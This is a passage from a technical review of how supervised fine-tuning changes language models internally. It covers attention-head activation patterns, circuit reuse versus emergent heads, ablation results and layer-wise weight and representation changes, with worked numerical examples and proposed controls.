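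By the paper's formula, the kurtosis divided by the number of heads also gives the minimum share of the variance that at least one head must account for. Gemma 7B has 448 heads and had a kurtosis of 241 before training, so that minimum was 54%. After training, it was 29%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 9% to 4%. These figures assume that the table gives averages over separate patterns for each dataset.

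Zhao and colleagues conclude that SFT raises activation levels across the heads. The three statistics can't show this, because doubling every score would leave them all unchanged. If four heads score 1, 1, 1 and 5, the Gini coefficient is 0.375. It falls to 0.25 if every score rises by 1, but also if only the highest score changes, dropping from 5 to 3. Average scores before and after training would show which of these happened.

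### How a lower loss changes the scores

A head's score can fall even when the model comes to depend on it more. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is how strongly the model favors that answer. Before fine-tuning, one head adds 1 to $z$ and the rest of the network subtracts 1. After fine-tuning, the head adds 4.6 and the rest adds nothing.

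| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Head's contribution to $z$ | 1 | 4.6 |
| Probability of the right answer | 50% | 99% |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Head's score, ignoring its sign | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Rise in loss with the head switched off | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ has magnitude one minus the probability of the right answer, so it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01. The head's score therefore falls by about 90%, even though switching the head off would now raise the loss slightly more than before. The straight-line estimate fails because the loss is nearly flat when the probability of the right answer is near 99%, but rises steeply as that probability falls.

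Training improves some predictions much more than others, so it can lower some heads' scores by a larger proportion than others. That changes the Gini coefficient and the other statistics, which would stay the same if every score fell by the same proportion. In the "It is 56" example from the first section, suppose training raises the probability of "It" from 0.5 to 0.99, "is" from 0.8 to 0.99, and "56" from 0.1 to 0.4. The gradient at "56" then shrinks by a third, while the gradients at "It" and "is" almost vanish. Heads that help with phrasing would lose nearly all their score relative to heads that help with arithmetic, even if no head had changed what it does.

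This could affect the real results, because models often learn the expected form of an answer early in SFT. If a few heads strongly influenced the parts of the answer that set its form, the whole pattern would become more even once the model had learned those parts.

One control would be to train only the final matrix, after the last layer. The heads would do exactly what they did before, so any change in their scores could only come from the changed predictions and gradients. If the Gini coefficient fell nearly as much as it does in ordinary SFT, a drop in the coefficient would be poor evidence that training had changed how the model uses its heads.

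Another control is to switch off (ablate) heads in both the base and fine-tuned models and compare the drops in accuracy. Ablation measures their effect directly but is slower than using gradients. Testing each head of Llama 3 8B separately takes 1,024 benchmark runs, whereas gradients give all the scores in a single pass through the data. Researchers could use gradients to find promising heads and ablation to check them.

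### Mathematics and code, text reasoning

To see whether different tasks use different heads, Zhao and colleagues computed correlations between the tasks before, during and after SFT. They call the measure they compared "change rates of activation patterns", which is confusing for the results before SFT, when nothing has changed yet.

After SFT, mathematics and code formed one group of tasks and text reasoning formed another. Correlations between tasks also fell, which the team interprets as greater specialisation. This is compatible with the more even scores, since each task could rely on more heads than before while sharing fewer of them with other tasks.

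The groups are consistent with evidence that training on code usually helps with mathematics. But a correlation is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on mathematics seems to help less with code.

Answer length might explain the groups as well as subject matter does. GSM8K, MATH and SGSM require worked solutions or programs, while HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC need only a short answer. Krishna and colleagues found that fine-tuning on long or short answers also changes the length of a model's answers on other tasks. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train on GSM8K with only final numbers as answers and on ARC with written explanations. If GSM8K were then grouped with the text-reasoning tasks, the groups would reflect the form of the answer more than the skill.

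A simpler explanation for the lower correlations may also be that a few extreme scores became less extreme. Suppose that one of 1,024 heads scores 10 above the average on two tasks, and that the other scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation between the two patterns is about 0.975. If the unusual head drops to 2 above the average on both tasks, the correlation falls to 0.61, even though the other 1,023 heads haven't changed. The kurtosis figures show that extreme scores became less dominant during SFT, so correlations could have fallen without any head becoming more specialised. Correlating the heads' ranks instead of their scores would reduce this problem.

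The correlation between two datasets for the same task would be a useful baseline for comparing different tasks. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports such correlations for the language model BERT and a translation model. The researchers removed heads one at a time and measured the effect on two test sets from different domains. The effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5 in both models, so the same heads tended to matter on new data. If two different tasks correlated about as strongly as two datasets for one task, their patterns of head use would be little evidence of specialisation.

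### Adding up simple tasks

Zhao and colleagues then asked whether a task that needs two skills changes the heads in the same way as the separate skills combined. In one of their examples, the two basic tasks are solving a puzzle about chickens and rabbits, which takes mathematics, and building a binary tree in Python, which takes programming. The complex task is writing a Python program to solve the puzzle, which takes both skills.

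For each task, they subtracted the activation pattern before SFT from the pattern after it. They wrote the change on the complex task as a weighted sum of the changes on $n$ basic tasks:

$$\Delta AP^{\text{complex}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\Delta AP^{\text{basic}_i} + \epsilon$$

Least squares gives the weights $\alpha_i$ that minimize the sum of squared errors, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. $R^2$ is the share of the variance across heads that the weighted sum explains.

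An example with three heads and invented numbers shows how this works.

| Head | Change on GSM8K | Change on CodeSearchNet | Weighted sum | Change on SGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |

The best weights are 0.5 for each basic task. The squared errors add up to 0.0525, and the squared deviations of the SGSM changes from their mean add up to 0.585, so $R^2$ is 1 − 0.0525/0.585, or 0.91. A good fit is easy to get with two weights and only three heads, but in a real model the two weights have to fit hundreds of heads, so ordinary overfitting isn't a concern.

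The team used SGSM as the complex task and the other six datasets as basic tasks. GSM8K and CodeSearchNet gave the best fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.97. The team repeated the test on Infinity Instruct, a large collection of instructions tagged by required skill. The basic sets covered mathematics, logical reasoning, programming, education and consulting, finance and business, and law. For instructions that needed both logical reasoning and programming, the basic sets for those two skills gave the best fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.95.

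The paper gives exact $R^2$ values only for the best fit in each experiment and plots the others. How the best fit compares with the others matters more than its high value. If HellaSwag and Winogrande together also gave 0.95 for SGSM, we would learn little about mathematics and code from the 0.97 that GSM8K and CodeSearchNet gave. All SFT may change some heads in similar ways, for instance by teaching the model when to stop, which would raise $R^2$ for every combination.

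Still, the expected pair came first both times. Six basic tasks form 15 pairs. If all pairs were equally likely to come first, and MATH counted as an acceptable substitute for GSM8K, this would happen about 1% of the time, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance.

Similar wording is a more serious alternative explanation. SGSM pairs elementary word problems, like those in GSM8K, with programs, like those in CodeSearchNet, so the heads might respond to these kinds of text whether or not the model uses the skills. As a control, researchers could train on GSM8K problems with wrong solutions and on CodeSearchNet functions with the wrong descriptions. If the combined pattern of head use from these two datasets fitted SGSM just as well, the result would reflect the kind of text more than the skills.

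Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned enough from basic tasks will approach the state of one trained directly on the complex task, but the regression doesn't establish this. Two models can have similar scores for every head even though the heads behave differently, because each score reduces a whole attention matrix to one number. The team also tested the patterns' practical value more directly by using them to choose training data in two experiments.

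### When one head produces the fit

A few extreme heads can make a regression look successful even when it doesn't fit most heads. If the numbers in the earlier example are changes during SFT, one of 1,024 heads changes by 10 on both tasks, and the rest change independently on each task with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a single basic task, $R^2$ is the squared correlation, and here it is about 0.95. Without the extreme head, it is close to zero.

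The two tasks in this example share a change in only one head, yet the fit is as good as the one for Infinity Instruct. Real patterns may have the same problem, since a single head accounts for a large share of the variance in Gemma 7B. But the published kurtosis figures describe the patterns themselves, while the regression uses changes in the patterns, which could be less extreme.

The obvious control is to leave out the most extreme heads one by one and repeat the regression. If $R^2$ stayed near 0.97 without the top ten, the relation would hold across much of the network, but if $R^2$ fell sharply, the result would apply only to those ten.

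A result that depends on a few heads could still be important. When researchers switched off heads in Llama 3.1 8B for *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), two heads accounted for most of the drop in performance on GSM8K. Removing extreme heads from the regression might therefore remove the heads that matter most. Researchers would also need to switch off those heads in the fine-tuned model. If performance fell on SGSM and GSM8K but not on HellaSwag, the shared heads would be doing something specific to mathematics. If it fell on all three, the high $R^2$ might only reflect heads that every task needs.

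### The first steps of training

He and colleagues had found that the loss on unseen tasks reaches its lowest point within 50 steps. Zhao and colleagues looked for a similarly early change in the heads. They saved checkpoints during SFT and compared each checkpoint's activation pattern with the base model's on the same task. They measured similarity by correlation and difference by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the scores.

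The patterns changed rapidly in the first steps. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports similar timing with a different method. The researchers built circuits (subsets of components selected to explain a behaviour) every 100 steps during SFT on long mathematics solutions. About half of the heads that joined the circuits did so by step 100, and most of the new heads remained until the end.

An early change in activation patterns is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the loss usually falls fastest at the start of training, and any measure based on the loss would probably change quickly then too. Plotting the patterns against the loss instead of the number of steps would help, because two checkpoints with the same loss but very different patterns must differ in something other than how well they predict overall.

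OPT-6.7B's attention-head patterns changed more than those of the other models on most tasks, especially on MATH. The team suggests that its initial patterns were poorly suited to difficult mathematics, so it needed more examples. The team concludes that stronger models need less data to adapt because they already have more of the necessary knowledge.

That conclusion fits the experiments with s1 and LIMO, but the activation patterns add little support. Mean squared error depends on the scale of the scores. If one model's scores are five times as large as another's, the same proportional change produces an error 25 times as large. A weaker model is likely to have a higher loss on MATH, so its gradients and scores may be larger to begin with. Dividing each pattern by its mean score before comparing models would remove this difference in scale. Even then, three models from different families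 are too few to separate prior knowledge from differences in architecture and pretraining.

### Few steps or few parameters?

According to the paper's abstract, "changes in a few parameters" can greatly affect activation patterns. The evidence is that the patterns change after a few training steps. But a single step of full fine-tuning can change all of a model's billions of parameters, though most of the changes will be very small at a learning rate of one millionth. The experiment therefore supports a claim about small parameter changes, but it doesn't show that changing only a few parameters is enough.

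To test the stronger claim, researchers could take a fine-tuned model and reset all parameters to their original values except the 1% that changed most. If the activation pattern still resembled that of the fully fine-tuned model, a small share of the parameters would be enough to produce it. As a control, they could keep a random 1% instead. They should also measure accuracy, because the model might lose its new ability even if the pattern remains.

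Fine-tuning with LoRA is another test. LoRA trains few parameters, but the update it learns can change every entry of a weight matrix. Finding the same pattern of attention head use after LoRA would show that SFT can produce the pattern by training few parameters, but not that the pattern depends on only a few of the original weights.

### Trained tasks and unseen tasks

The checkpoint results have a more basic limitation as evidence about transfer, because they compare a model's activation pattern on a task before and after training on that same task. To study transfer, researchers would need to train a model on one task, such as CodeSearchNet, and compute its activation pattern on another that it wasn't trained on, such as GSM8K.

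Researchers could repeat this for many pairs of tasks and compare the change in pattern with the change in accuracy. If shared heads help explain transfer, pairs with similar patterns should show larger gains. The comparison should include pairs with negative transfer, because tasks that rely on the same heads might also interfere with each other. It should also include a simpler predictor, such as the similarity of the training and test texts, to test whether adding the patterns improves the prediction.

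Even a strong relation wouldn't show that a changed use of heads caused the gain. SFT also updates the MLP blocks, which activation patterns don't include. A head's score can change because a later MLP block now uses its output differently, even if the head computes the same thing as before. Researchers could freeze the attention matrices and train only the MLP blocks. If accuracy on unseen tasks rose just as much, the gain wouldn't require any change to the heads' weights.

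A more direct test would change the attention without changing any weights, as Katz and Wolf (2024) do in *Reversed Attention*. They found that the gradient calculation implicitly produces a second attention matrix, and they used it to alter a model's attention while the model was running. To test transfer, researchers could insert the fine-tuned model's attention matrices into the base model and measure how much of the gain appears on an unseen task. If hardly any did, the gain would more likely come from the information the heads pass on, or from the MLP blocks, than from which tokens the heads attend to.

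## Does fine-tuning build new machinery or use what was there?

Current experiments suggest that fine-tuning mostly strengthens and extends what pretraining built. Fine-tuned models keep many of the components the original model used for a task, and abilities that seem lost often return after a little more training. Some attention heads appear to matter only after fine-tuning, but switching them off has had inconsistent effects.

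If fine-tuning reuses existing machinery, a small change should produce most of the gain, and the same components should perform the same functions before and after. If it builds new machinery, the fine-tuned model should depend on components that the original model did not need. Researchers test these predictions by removing components, copying their outputs from one model to another, and reading information from the hidden states.

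### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) presents the best-known version of the view that fine-tuning uses what was already there. According to its superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

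"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, the researchers judged 45% of its answers excellent, compared with 50% in a general sample.

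These are judgements of chat answers, where tone and layout count for a lot. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) used benchmarks with objective scoring instead. The performance of Llama and Mistral models on mathematics, code and other tasks improved as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples. The paper calls the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. But performance would also improve steadily if a model needed many examples to use an existing ability reliably, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning builds anything new.

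### How much information does a model need?

Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "abilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced both with a length. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches this score with the help of a model's weights $\theta$:

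$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The length includes any prompt, training examples or LoRA matrices in the program, but not the model itself or standard Python libraries. The hypothesis is that, with a pretrained model available, short programs are enough for many otherwise complex tasks. No procedure can find the shortest possible program, so the team tried prompts, training on compressed examples, and LoRA, and kept the shortest program they found for each score.

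The three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without any help. A program of 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Programs this short consist mostly of a prompt, so most of that gain probably required no change to the weights. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did little better.

The smallest model, SmolLM3 3B, fits the hypothesis less well. Its GSM8K score levelled off only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all its weights. That figure probably overstates the length needed, because the training data was only about 30 million bits, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training should be more than a thousand times shorter.

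Vergara-Browne and colleagues also revisit an argument against the hypothesis. According to their summary, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts knowledge as superficial if a model can gain it by adjusting only its final matrix, and finds that GSM8K requires more than this. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this method on Olmo3-7B, it produced longer programs and lower scores than the alternatives. Its failure therefore shows that adjusting only the final matrix is a poor way to adapt a model, not that the model lacked the ability.

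However, program length measures information, and a small amount of information could still produce new machinery. For example, a program that contains a few hundred examples and trains the network on them is short, but the training could rearrange much of the network. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it does.

### A thin change over an intact ability

Researchers can't easily tell whether an ability is new without knowing what the model could do before. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building small models with known abilities. In the main experiment, they pretrained a transformer on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. One of its tasks was to count how often a given letter appeared. In one version, the letter to count was "a" 99.9% of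 the time. They then fine-tuned the model to count "b".

The fine-tuning strings offered a shortcut. In some or all of them, "b" appeared exactly once more than "a", so the model could count "a" as before and add one. For "abcbab", this gives the right answer, 3. For "abbb", it gives 2 instead of 3. When pretraining had rarely asked about "b", the model relied on the shortcut and appeared to forget how to count "a". Three tests suggested that it had not forgotten:

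- Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count "a" and made it worse at counting "b".
- A probe, here a simple linear classifier, could still read the number of "a"s from the hidden states.
- When the team trained it to count "a" again, it recovered in about 3,000 steps. A model that had never learned to count "a" took 4,500, and managed it only at a higher learning rate.

The team calls the added step a wrapper. If $f$ is the original procedure, fine-tuning has produced $g(f(x))$, where $g$ adds one. The search for neurons to remove uses examples of the original task, but removing 15 neurons could hardly create a counting procedure from nothing. The saving in training steps, about a third, is less impressive. Recovery was much faster when pretraining had covered both letters well, taking 100 to 1,000 steps.

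The team tested the idea on models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. When retraining began, two of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, as did a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models had reached 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, and all three were between 75% and 81%. The fine-tuned models' faster early relearning indicates that the ability had survived in some form.

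The result matters for negative transfer, because a score can collapse while the model keeps the underlying ability. But it depends on low learning rates. The experiments used a tenth and a hundredth of the pretraining average, and at the higher of these, the model that relied on the shortcut lost some of the information that the probe had detected.

### The same circuit before and after fine-tuning

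In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a real case of transfer in which Llama-7B gets much better at tracking objects in a text after fine-tuning on arithmetic. Each test prompt describes seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q"), and the model has to name what one of them contains. Guessing among the seven objects is right 14% of the time.

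To find the circuit for this task, the team used path patching. They ran the model on a question and on a scrambled version of it, then replaced the signal from one component to another with its value from the scrambled run. If the right answer became much less likely, the heads involved joined the circuit. After dropping heads that contributed less than 1%, they had 72, in four groups:

1. One group gathers information about the text around each box label.
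2. A second works out the position of the right object.
3. A third carries that position to the end of the text.
4. The last uses it to find the object and fetch its name.

The team then tested how well these 72 heads work alone in four models. They replaced each remaining head's output with its average, which removes whatever depends on the particular question, and left all MLP blocks in place.

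| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model (%) | The 72 heads alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The original circuit therefore survives fine-tuning, and in the arithmetic models it scores higher on its own than the whole original model did.

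The team emphasises that the original 72-head circuit keeps at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. The share of the accuracy gain that the circuit reproduces is more informative about transfer. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, and the circuit accounts for 7 of those points in Goat-7B and 6 in FLoat-7B, while the rest depends on other heads. When the team searched for circuits in these two models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72, so more than half were additions.

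To find out what the heads do, the team copied their outputs between different questions. Suppose the correct object comes third in one text and first in another. If copying a head's output from the first text into the second makes the model name the second text's third object, the output encodes the object's position rather than its name. Each group of heads did the same job in the fine-tuned models as in the original, and the added heads did the same job as the group they joined. Fine-tuning seems to have added heads to an existing procedure rather than building a new one.

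In a final experiment, the team tried to locate the improvement by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same question and copying head outputs from the fine-tuned model into the original. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name was enough for the original to match the fine-tuned model's accuracy. But these heads come last in the chain, so their output already includes any earlier improvement, and copying it is close to copying the answer. Copying the outputs of the heads that carry the position also produced a gain, which is more informative because the original model still had to use that position to find the object. This gain suggests that at least part of the improvement happens before the final step.

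### Heads that join the circuit

*Thinking Sparks!* makes the strongest case for new components. Its method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, scores every connection between two components. Like path patching, it needs a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. The score of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

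$$s_{uv} = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot \bar{g}_v, \qquad \bar{g}_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\bar{g}_v$ is the average gradient of $L$ with respect to $v$'s input. $x$ and $x'$ are the network's initial representations of the clean and corrupted prompts, and the sum moves from $x'$ to $x$ in $m$ steps. At each step, $L$ measures how far the model's predictions are from those on the clean prompt. The method keeps the 5,000 connections with the largest absolute scores and then drops the weaker ones.

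Scores based on a single gradient, such as the activation patterns in the previous section, can underestimate a head's effect. In that section's example, a head scored only 0.05, although switching it off would have raised the loss by 0.68. Averaging the gradient over 100 steps, as the head's contribution grows from zero to full size, fixes this and gives a score of about 0.67.

The team counts a head as emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's. The starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned, and its circuit on AIME 2024 had 56 heads. SFT on long mathematics solutions added 34 heads, which mostly stayed once added. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, had 32 new heads. RL added only 19 or 20, and heads kept joining and leaving the circuit during training.

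These counts depend on the prompts as well as the weights. For the starting model, the clean prompt contained the opening of an ordinary answer, such as "To determine the...", and the corrupted prompt contained the opening of a long chain of thought. For the trained models, the team swapped the two. The circuits found before and after training therefore explain different behaviours, and a head could be counted in a trained model's circuit just because it helps continue a sentence like "Okay, so I have this problem".

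The paper's results show how much prompts can matter. Qwen3-8B reasons at length or answers directly, depending on a marker in the prompt. With long reasoning switched off, its circuit included many more heads, although its weights were the same. To attribute new heads to training, researchers would need to use the same pair of prompts before and after training.

New heads also don't guarantee better answers. After SFT, the 1.5B model lost more correct answers than it gained, often because it replaced a short calculation with a long, roundabout one. This fits the losses that Luo and colleagues found in small models trained on long solutions.

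### Switching the heads off

The team then set the outputs of selected heads to zero to see whether the trained models depended on them. In the distilled models, they compared emergent heads with heads found only in the starting model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a trivia quiz. They zeroed 5 to 10 heads at a time.

| Distilled model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
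|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| | Starting model's only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| | Trivia | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| | Starting model's only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| | Trivia | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Without the emergent heads, the 1.5B model solved one fewer problem out of 30 on AIME 2024 and three fewer on AIME 2025. On GPQA and on AMC, an easier competition, its scores fell more without the heads it had supposedly stopped using than without the emergent heads. The AMC scores are consistent with a test of 83 problems, so even the larger drop there is less than two standard errors.

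In the 7B model, switching off the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score by four problems. That is about one standard error, so it is not good evidence that the heads were harmful. Switching off any of the three groups of heads raised the score on this test by 10 points or more, and the simplest explanation is that the intact model scored low by chance. These results provide no evidence that the 7B model's reasoning depends on its emergent heads.

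When a model scores zero without certain heads, it needs those heads, but they don't necessarily do the reasoning. The 1.5B model could not solve a single problem without the trivia heads, even though nobody chose them for their role in mathematics. They may do something every task needs, such as keeping the text coherent.

The paper's most dramatic result has the same problem. Switching off about ten of the heads that emerged during SFT lowered scores from 13.3 to 0 on AIME 2024, from 38.5 to 0.05 on AMC and from 56.0 to 0.10 on MATH. Without a comparison with random heads from the same layers, we can't tell whether the model lost its new way of reasoning or its ability to write at all.

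It is also unclear whether the team switched off the heads in the model before or after SFT. The text describes a test of the model after SFT, but the "no ablation" scores are those of the model before SFT. If the team used the earlier model, the collapse would show that it already depended on the heads, which supports reuse. If they used the later model, the table has the wrong baseline, and the true drop was probably smaller because SFT had lowered the model's scores.

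The results also depend on how heads are removed. Part of a head's output is much the same for every prompt, and the rest varies with the prompt. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, so later layers receive input unlike anything they saw in training. Prakash and colleagues removed only the part that varies. *Thinking Sparks!* reports a similar test on the 1.5B distilled model, in which AMC accuracy fell from about 60% to about 50% whether emergent heads or the starting model's heads were removed. The paper argues that good averages are hard to define for long, varied solutions, and treats its results only as evidence of what happens under complete removal. That reading is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim that SFT built new reasoning heads.

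### Predicting the circuit before training

If fine-tuning develops what is already there, the original weights should contain some indication of which components will matter later. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to find it. (They are not the group that compared forgetting after SFT and RL.) They train the model on just 1% of the data, in one pass at 1% of the usual learning rate, to get the direction in which the weights start to move. Then they estimate each component's importance at the end of full training:

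$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E_{\text{before}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right] \cdot K\Delta\theta$$

$E$ is the component's estimated effect on the output, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in weights from the trial run, and $S$ is the rate at which $E$ changes with the weights. $K$ sets how far to continue in the same direction. Suppose a component's effect starts at 0.10 and grows by 0.02 per trial-sized step at first and by 0.04 per step after ten steps. The average of the two rates is 0.03, so the estimate for $K = 10$ is 0.10 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.40. The team averages the result over ten values of $K$.

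They compared the predicted top 50 components with the actual top 50 in a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B. All the tasks have one-token answers. In one task, the model has to supply the next word after "Aaron decided to give a drink to", where an earlier sentence has introduced Aaron and Amber.

| Task | Overlap with the original model (%) | Overlap with the prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated pattern | 22 | 28 |
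| Choose "he" or "she" | 18 | 36 |
| Name the other person | 20 | 32 |
| Fill in a missing program parameter | 24 | 28 |

The prediction did better on every task, but by only two to nine components out of 50, and it still missed about two thirds of the final list. The low overlap with the original model is weak evidence that fine-tuning replaces most of the machinery. The team estimates that the top ten components account for nearly 90% of the total effect, so most of the top 50 hardly matter, and small changes could reorder them. The comparison also needs a ceiling, such as the overlap between two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. If those runs shared only 40% of their top components, a prediction that matched 32% would be very good.

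The predictions were more useful for deciding which weights to train. On arithmetic questions, training only the 20% of weights with the highest predicted importance gave 98.8% accuracy. Choosing them by their importance in the original model gave 55.8%, and choosing at random gave 43.8%. This is evidence that a circuit found before training can be a poor guide to where a model will learn, though the best weights to train for a task are not necessarily the ones the trained model uses to perform it.

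The distance $K$ roughly indicates how much has to change. For tasks the model could already do fairly well, predictions worked best with $K$ below 10. For arithmetic and true-or-false logic, where its performance started near zero, they worked well with $K$ from 10 to 80. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the difference between adjusting an existing mechanism and building a missing one.

A simpler explanation for the low starting scores, though, is that the model wasn't answering in the expected form. One arithmetic question, 80 plus 29, has seven options, including "#####" and "dnfidlg". Guessing would get 14% on such questions and about 50% on the true-or-false ones, well above the model's near-zero scores. Learning the form of an answer may require a large change in the weights, even when the model can already do the sum.

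### Different tasks and amounts of training

The two answers conflict less than they seem to. The entity-tracking study argues for reuse, but its circuit grew from 72 heads to 175. *Thinking Sparks!* argues for new heads, but about two thirds of the heads and all the MLP blocks in the starting model's circuit remained there after distillation. Both found that a core of the original circuit survived and that training added to it. They differ mainly in what they call new, because a head can be new to a circuit and still do a job that other heads were already doing.

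The tasks and training also differ. Llama-7B could already track objects two thirds of the time, and each answer was a single word. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 13% of AIME 2024 problems, and five passes over long solutions taught it a very different way of writing. Fine-tuning may well add more components to the circuit in the second case, and *Thinking Sparks!* offers a similar explanation for its disagreement with Prakash and colleagues. But the two teams also used different prompts, methods of finding circuits and ways of removing heads, any of which could explain the disagreement. The amount of training seems to matter. *Thinking Sparks!* rebuilt the circuit on the same AIME problems every 100 steps of SFT, and about half of the added heads were in it by step 100. The rest appeared later. Prakash and colleagues did not follow their circuit during training, so we don't know whether it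 grew in the same way.

A stricter test would remove heads from the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same prompts and removal method, with random heads as a control. A head would count as new machinery only if removing it hurt the fine-tuned model's accuracy but not the original's, on questions that both models could answer with the head in place. If the original model already got the questions wrong, removing a head could not lower its accuracy, and the head could look new for that reason alone.

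Entity tracking is the most relevant case for transfer to unseen tasks, because the models improved at it after training on arithmetic. In this case, the evidence suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a procedure the models already had and spread it over more attention heads. No experiment has yet shown the same for the gains in science and programming that come from training on long mathematics solutions.

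## Which layers and features change?

SFT usually changes the upper layers of a network most, but the size of a change poorly predicts its effect on unseen tasks. Changes in the middle layers are more closely related to gains in accuracy. In one comparison, the model whose hidden states moved furthest lost less accuracy than one whose hidden states moved a third as far.

Researchers measure change in the weights, in the hidden states and next-token probabilities, and in the features that a second network extracts from the hidden states. Most of their findings are correlations, but in a few experiments they intervened by training only some layers, swapping layers between models, or blocking or removing features.

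### Weight changes layer by layer

Harada and colleagues compared the weights of their fine-tuned models with those of the base models and found larger changes in layers closer to the output. For each layer, they then computed the correlation between the size of the change and the overall gain in accuracy. The correlation was highest about 60% of the way from input to output, and the relation at that depth held across their models.

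This doesn't show that the middle layers produce the gains. A dataset that changes those layers more may raise scores for another reason, such as longer answers. Layers also tend to change together because they are all trained on the same loss. The team suggests training only the middle layers, a more direct test, but didn't try it.

They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer's hidden states on 9,974 prompts from the ten training datasets. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary. Points on a crumpled sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of 2, although the paper takes up three-dimensional space. SFT raised the intrinsic dimension in nine of ten models, mainly from about 60% depth upward. The overlap with the correlation peak suggests a connection, but each hidden state includes the outputs of all earlier layers, so the change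 may have begun in earlier layers.

In the last layer of OLMo-7B, the team measured what share of each prompt's 300 nearest neighbours came from the same dataset as the prompt. After training on MathInstruct, this share fell for every dataset except the two mathematical ones. The team suggests that this weaker separation between datasets could explain why models lose other abilities. However, a model can answer a question without encoding which dataset it comes from, and the analysis doesn't relate the weaker separation to test scores.

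### Similarity between the base and fine-tuned models

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and Mistral-7B. (They are not the group that studied attention heads.) They measured the weight change in each layer as

$$\Delta W = \sqrt{\sum_{W} \lVert W_{\text{SFT}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F^2}$$

which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The sum covers the attention matrices but leaves out the MLP blocks. In OLMo2-13B, the result rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last, which agrees with the pattern that Harada and colleagues found.

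For hidden states, one of the team's measures was centred kernel alignment (CKA). It compares two tables, $K_b$ and $K_s$, which give the similarity between every pair of inputs in the base and SFT models, after centring:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_b K_s)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_b^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_s^2)}}$$

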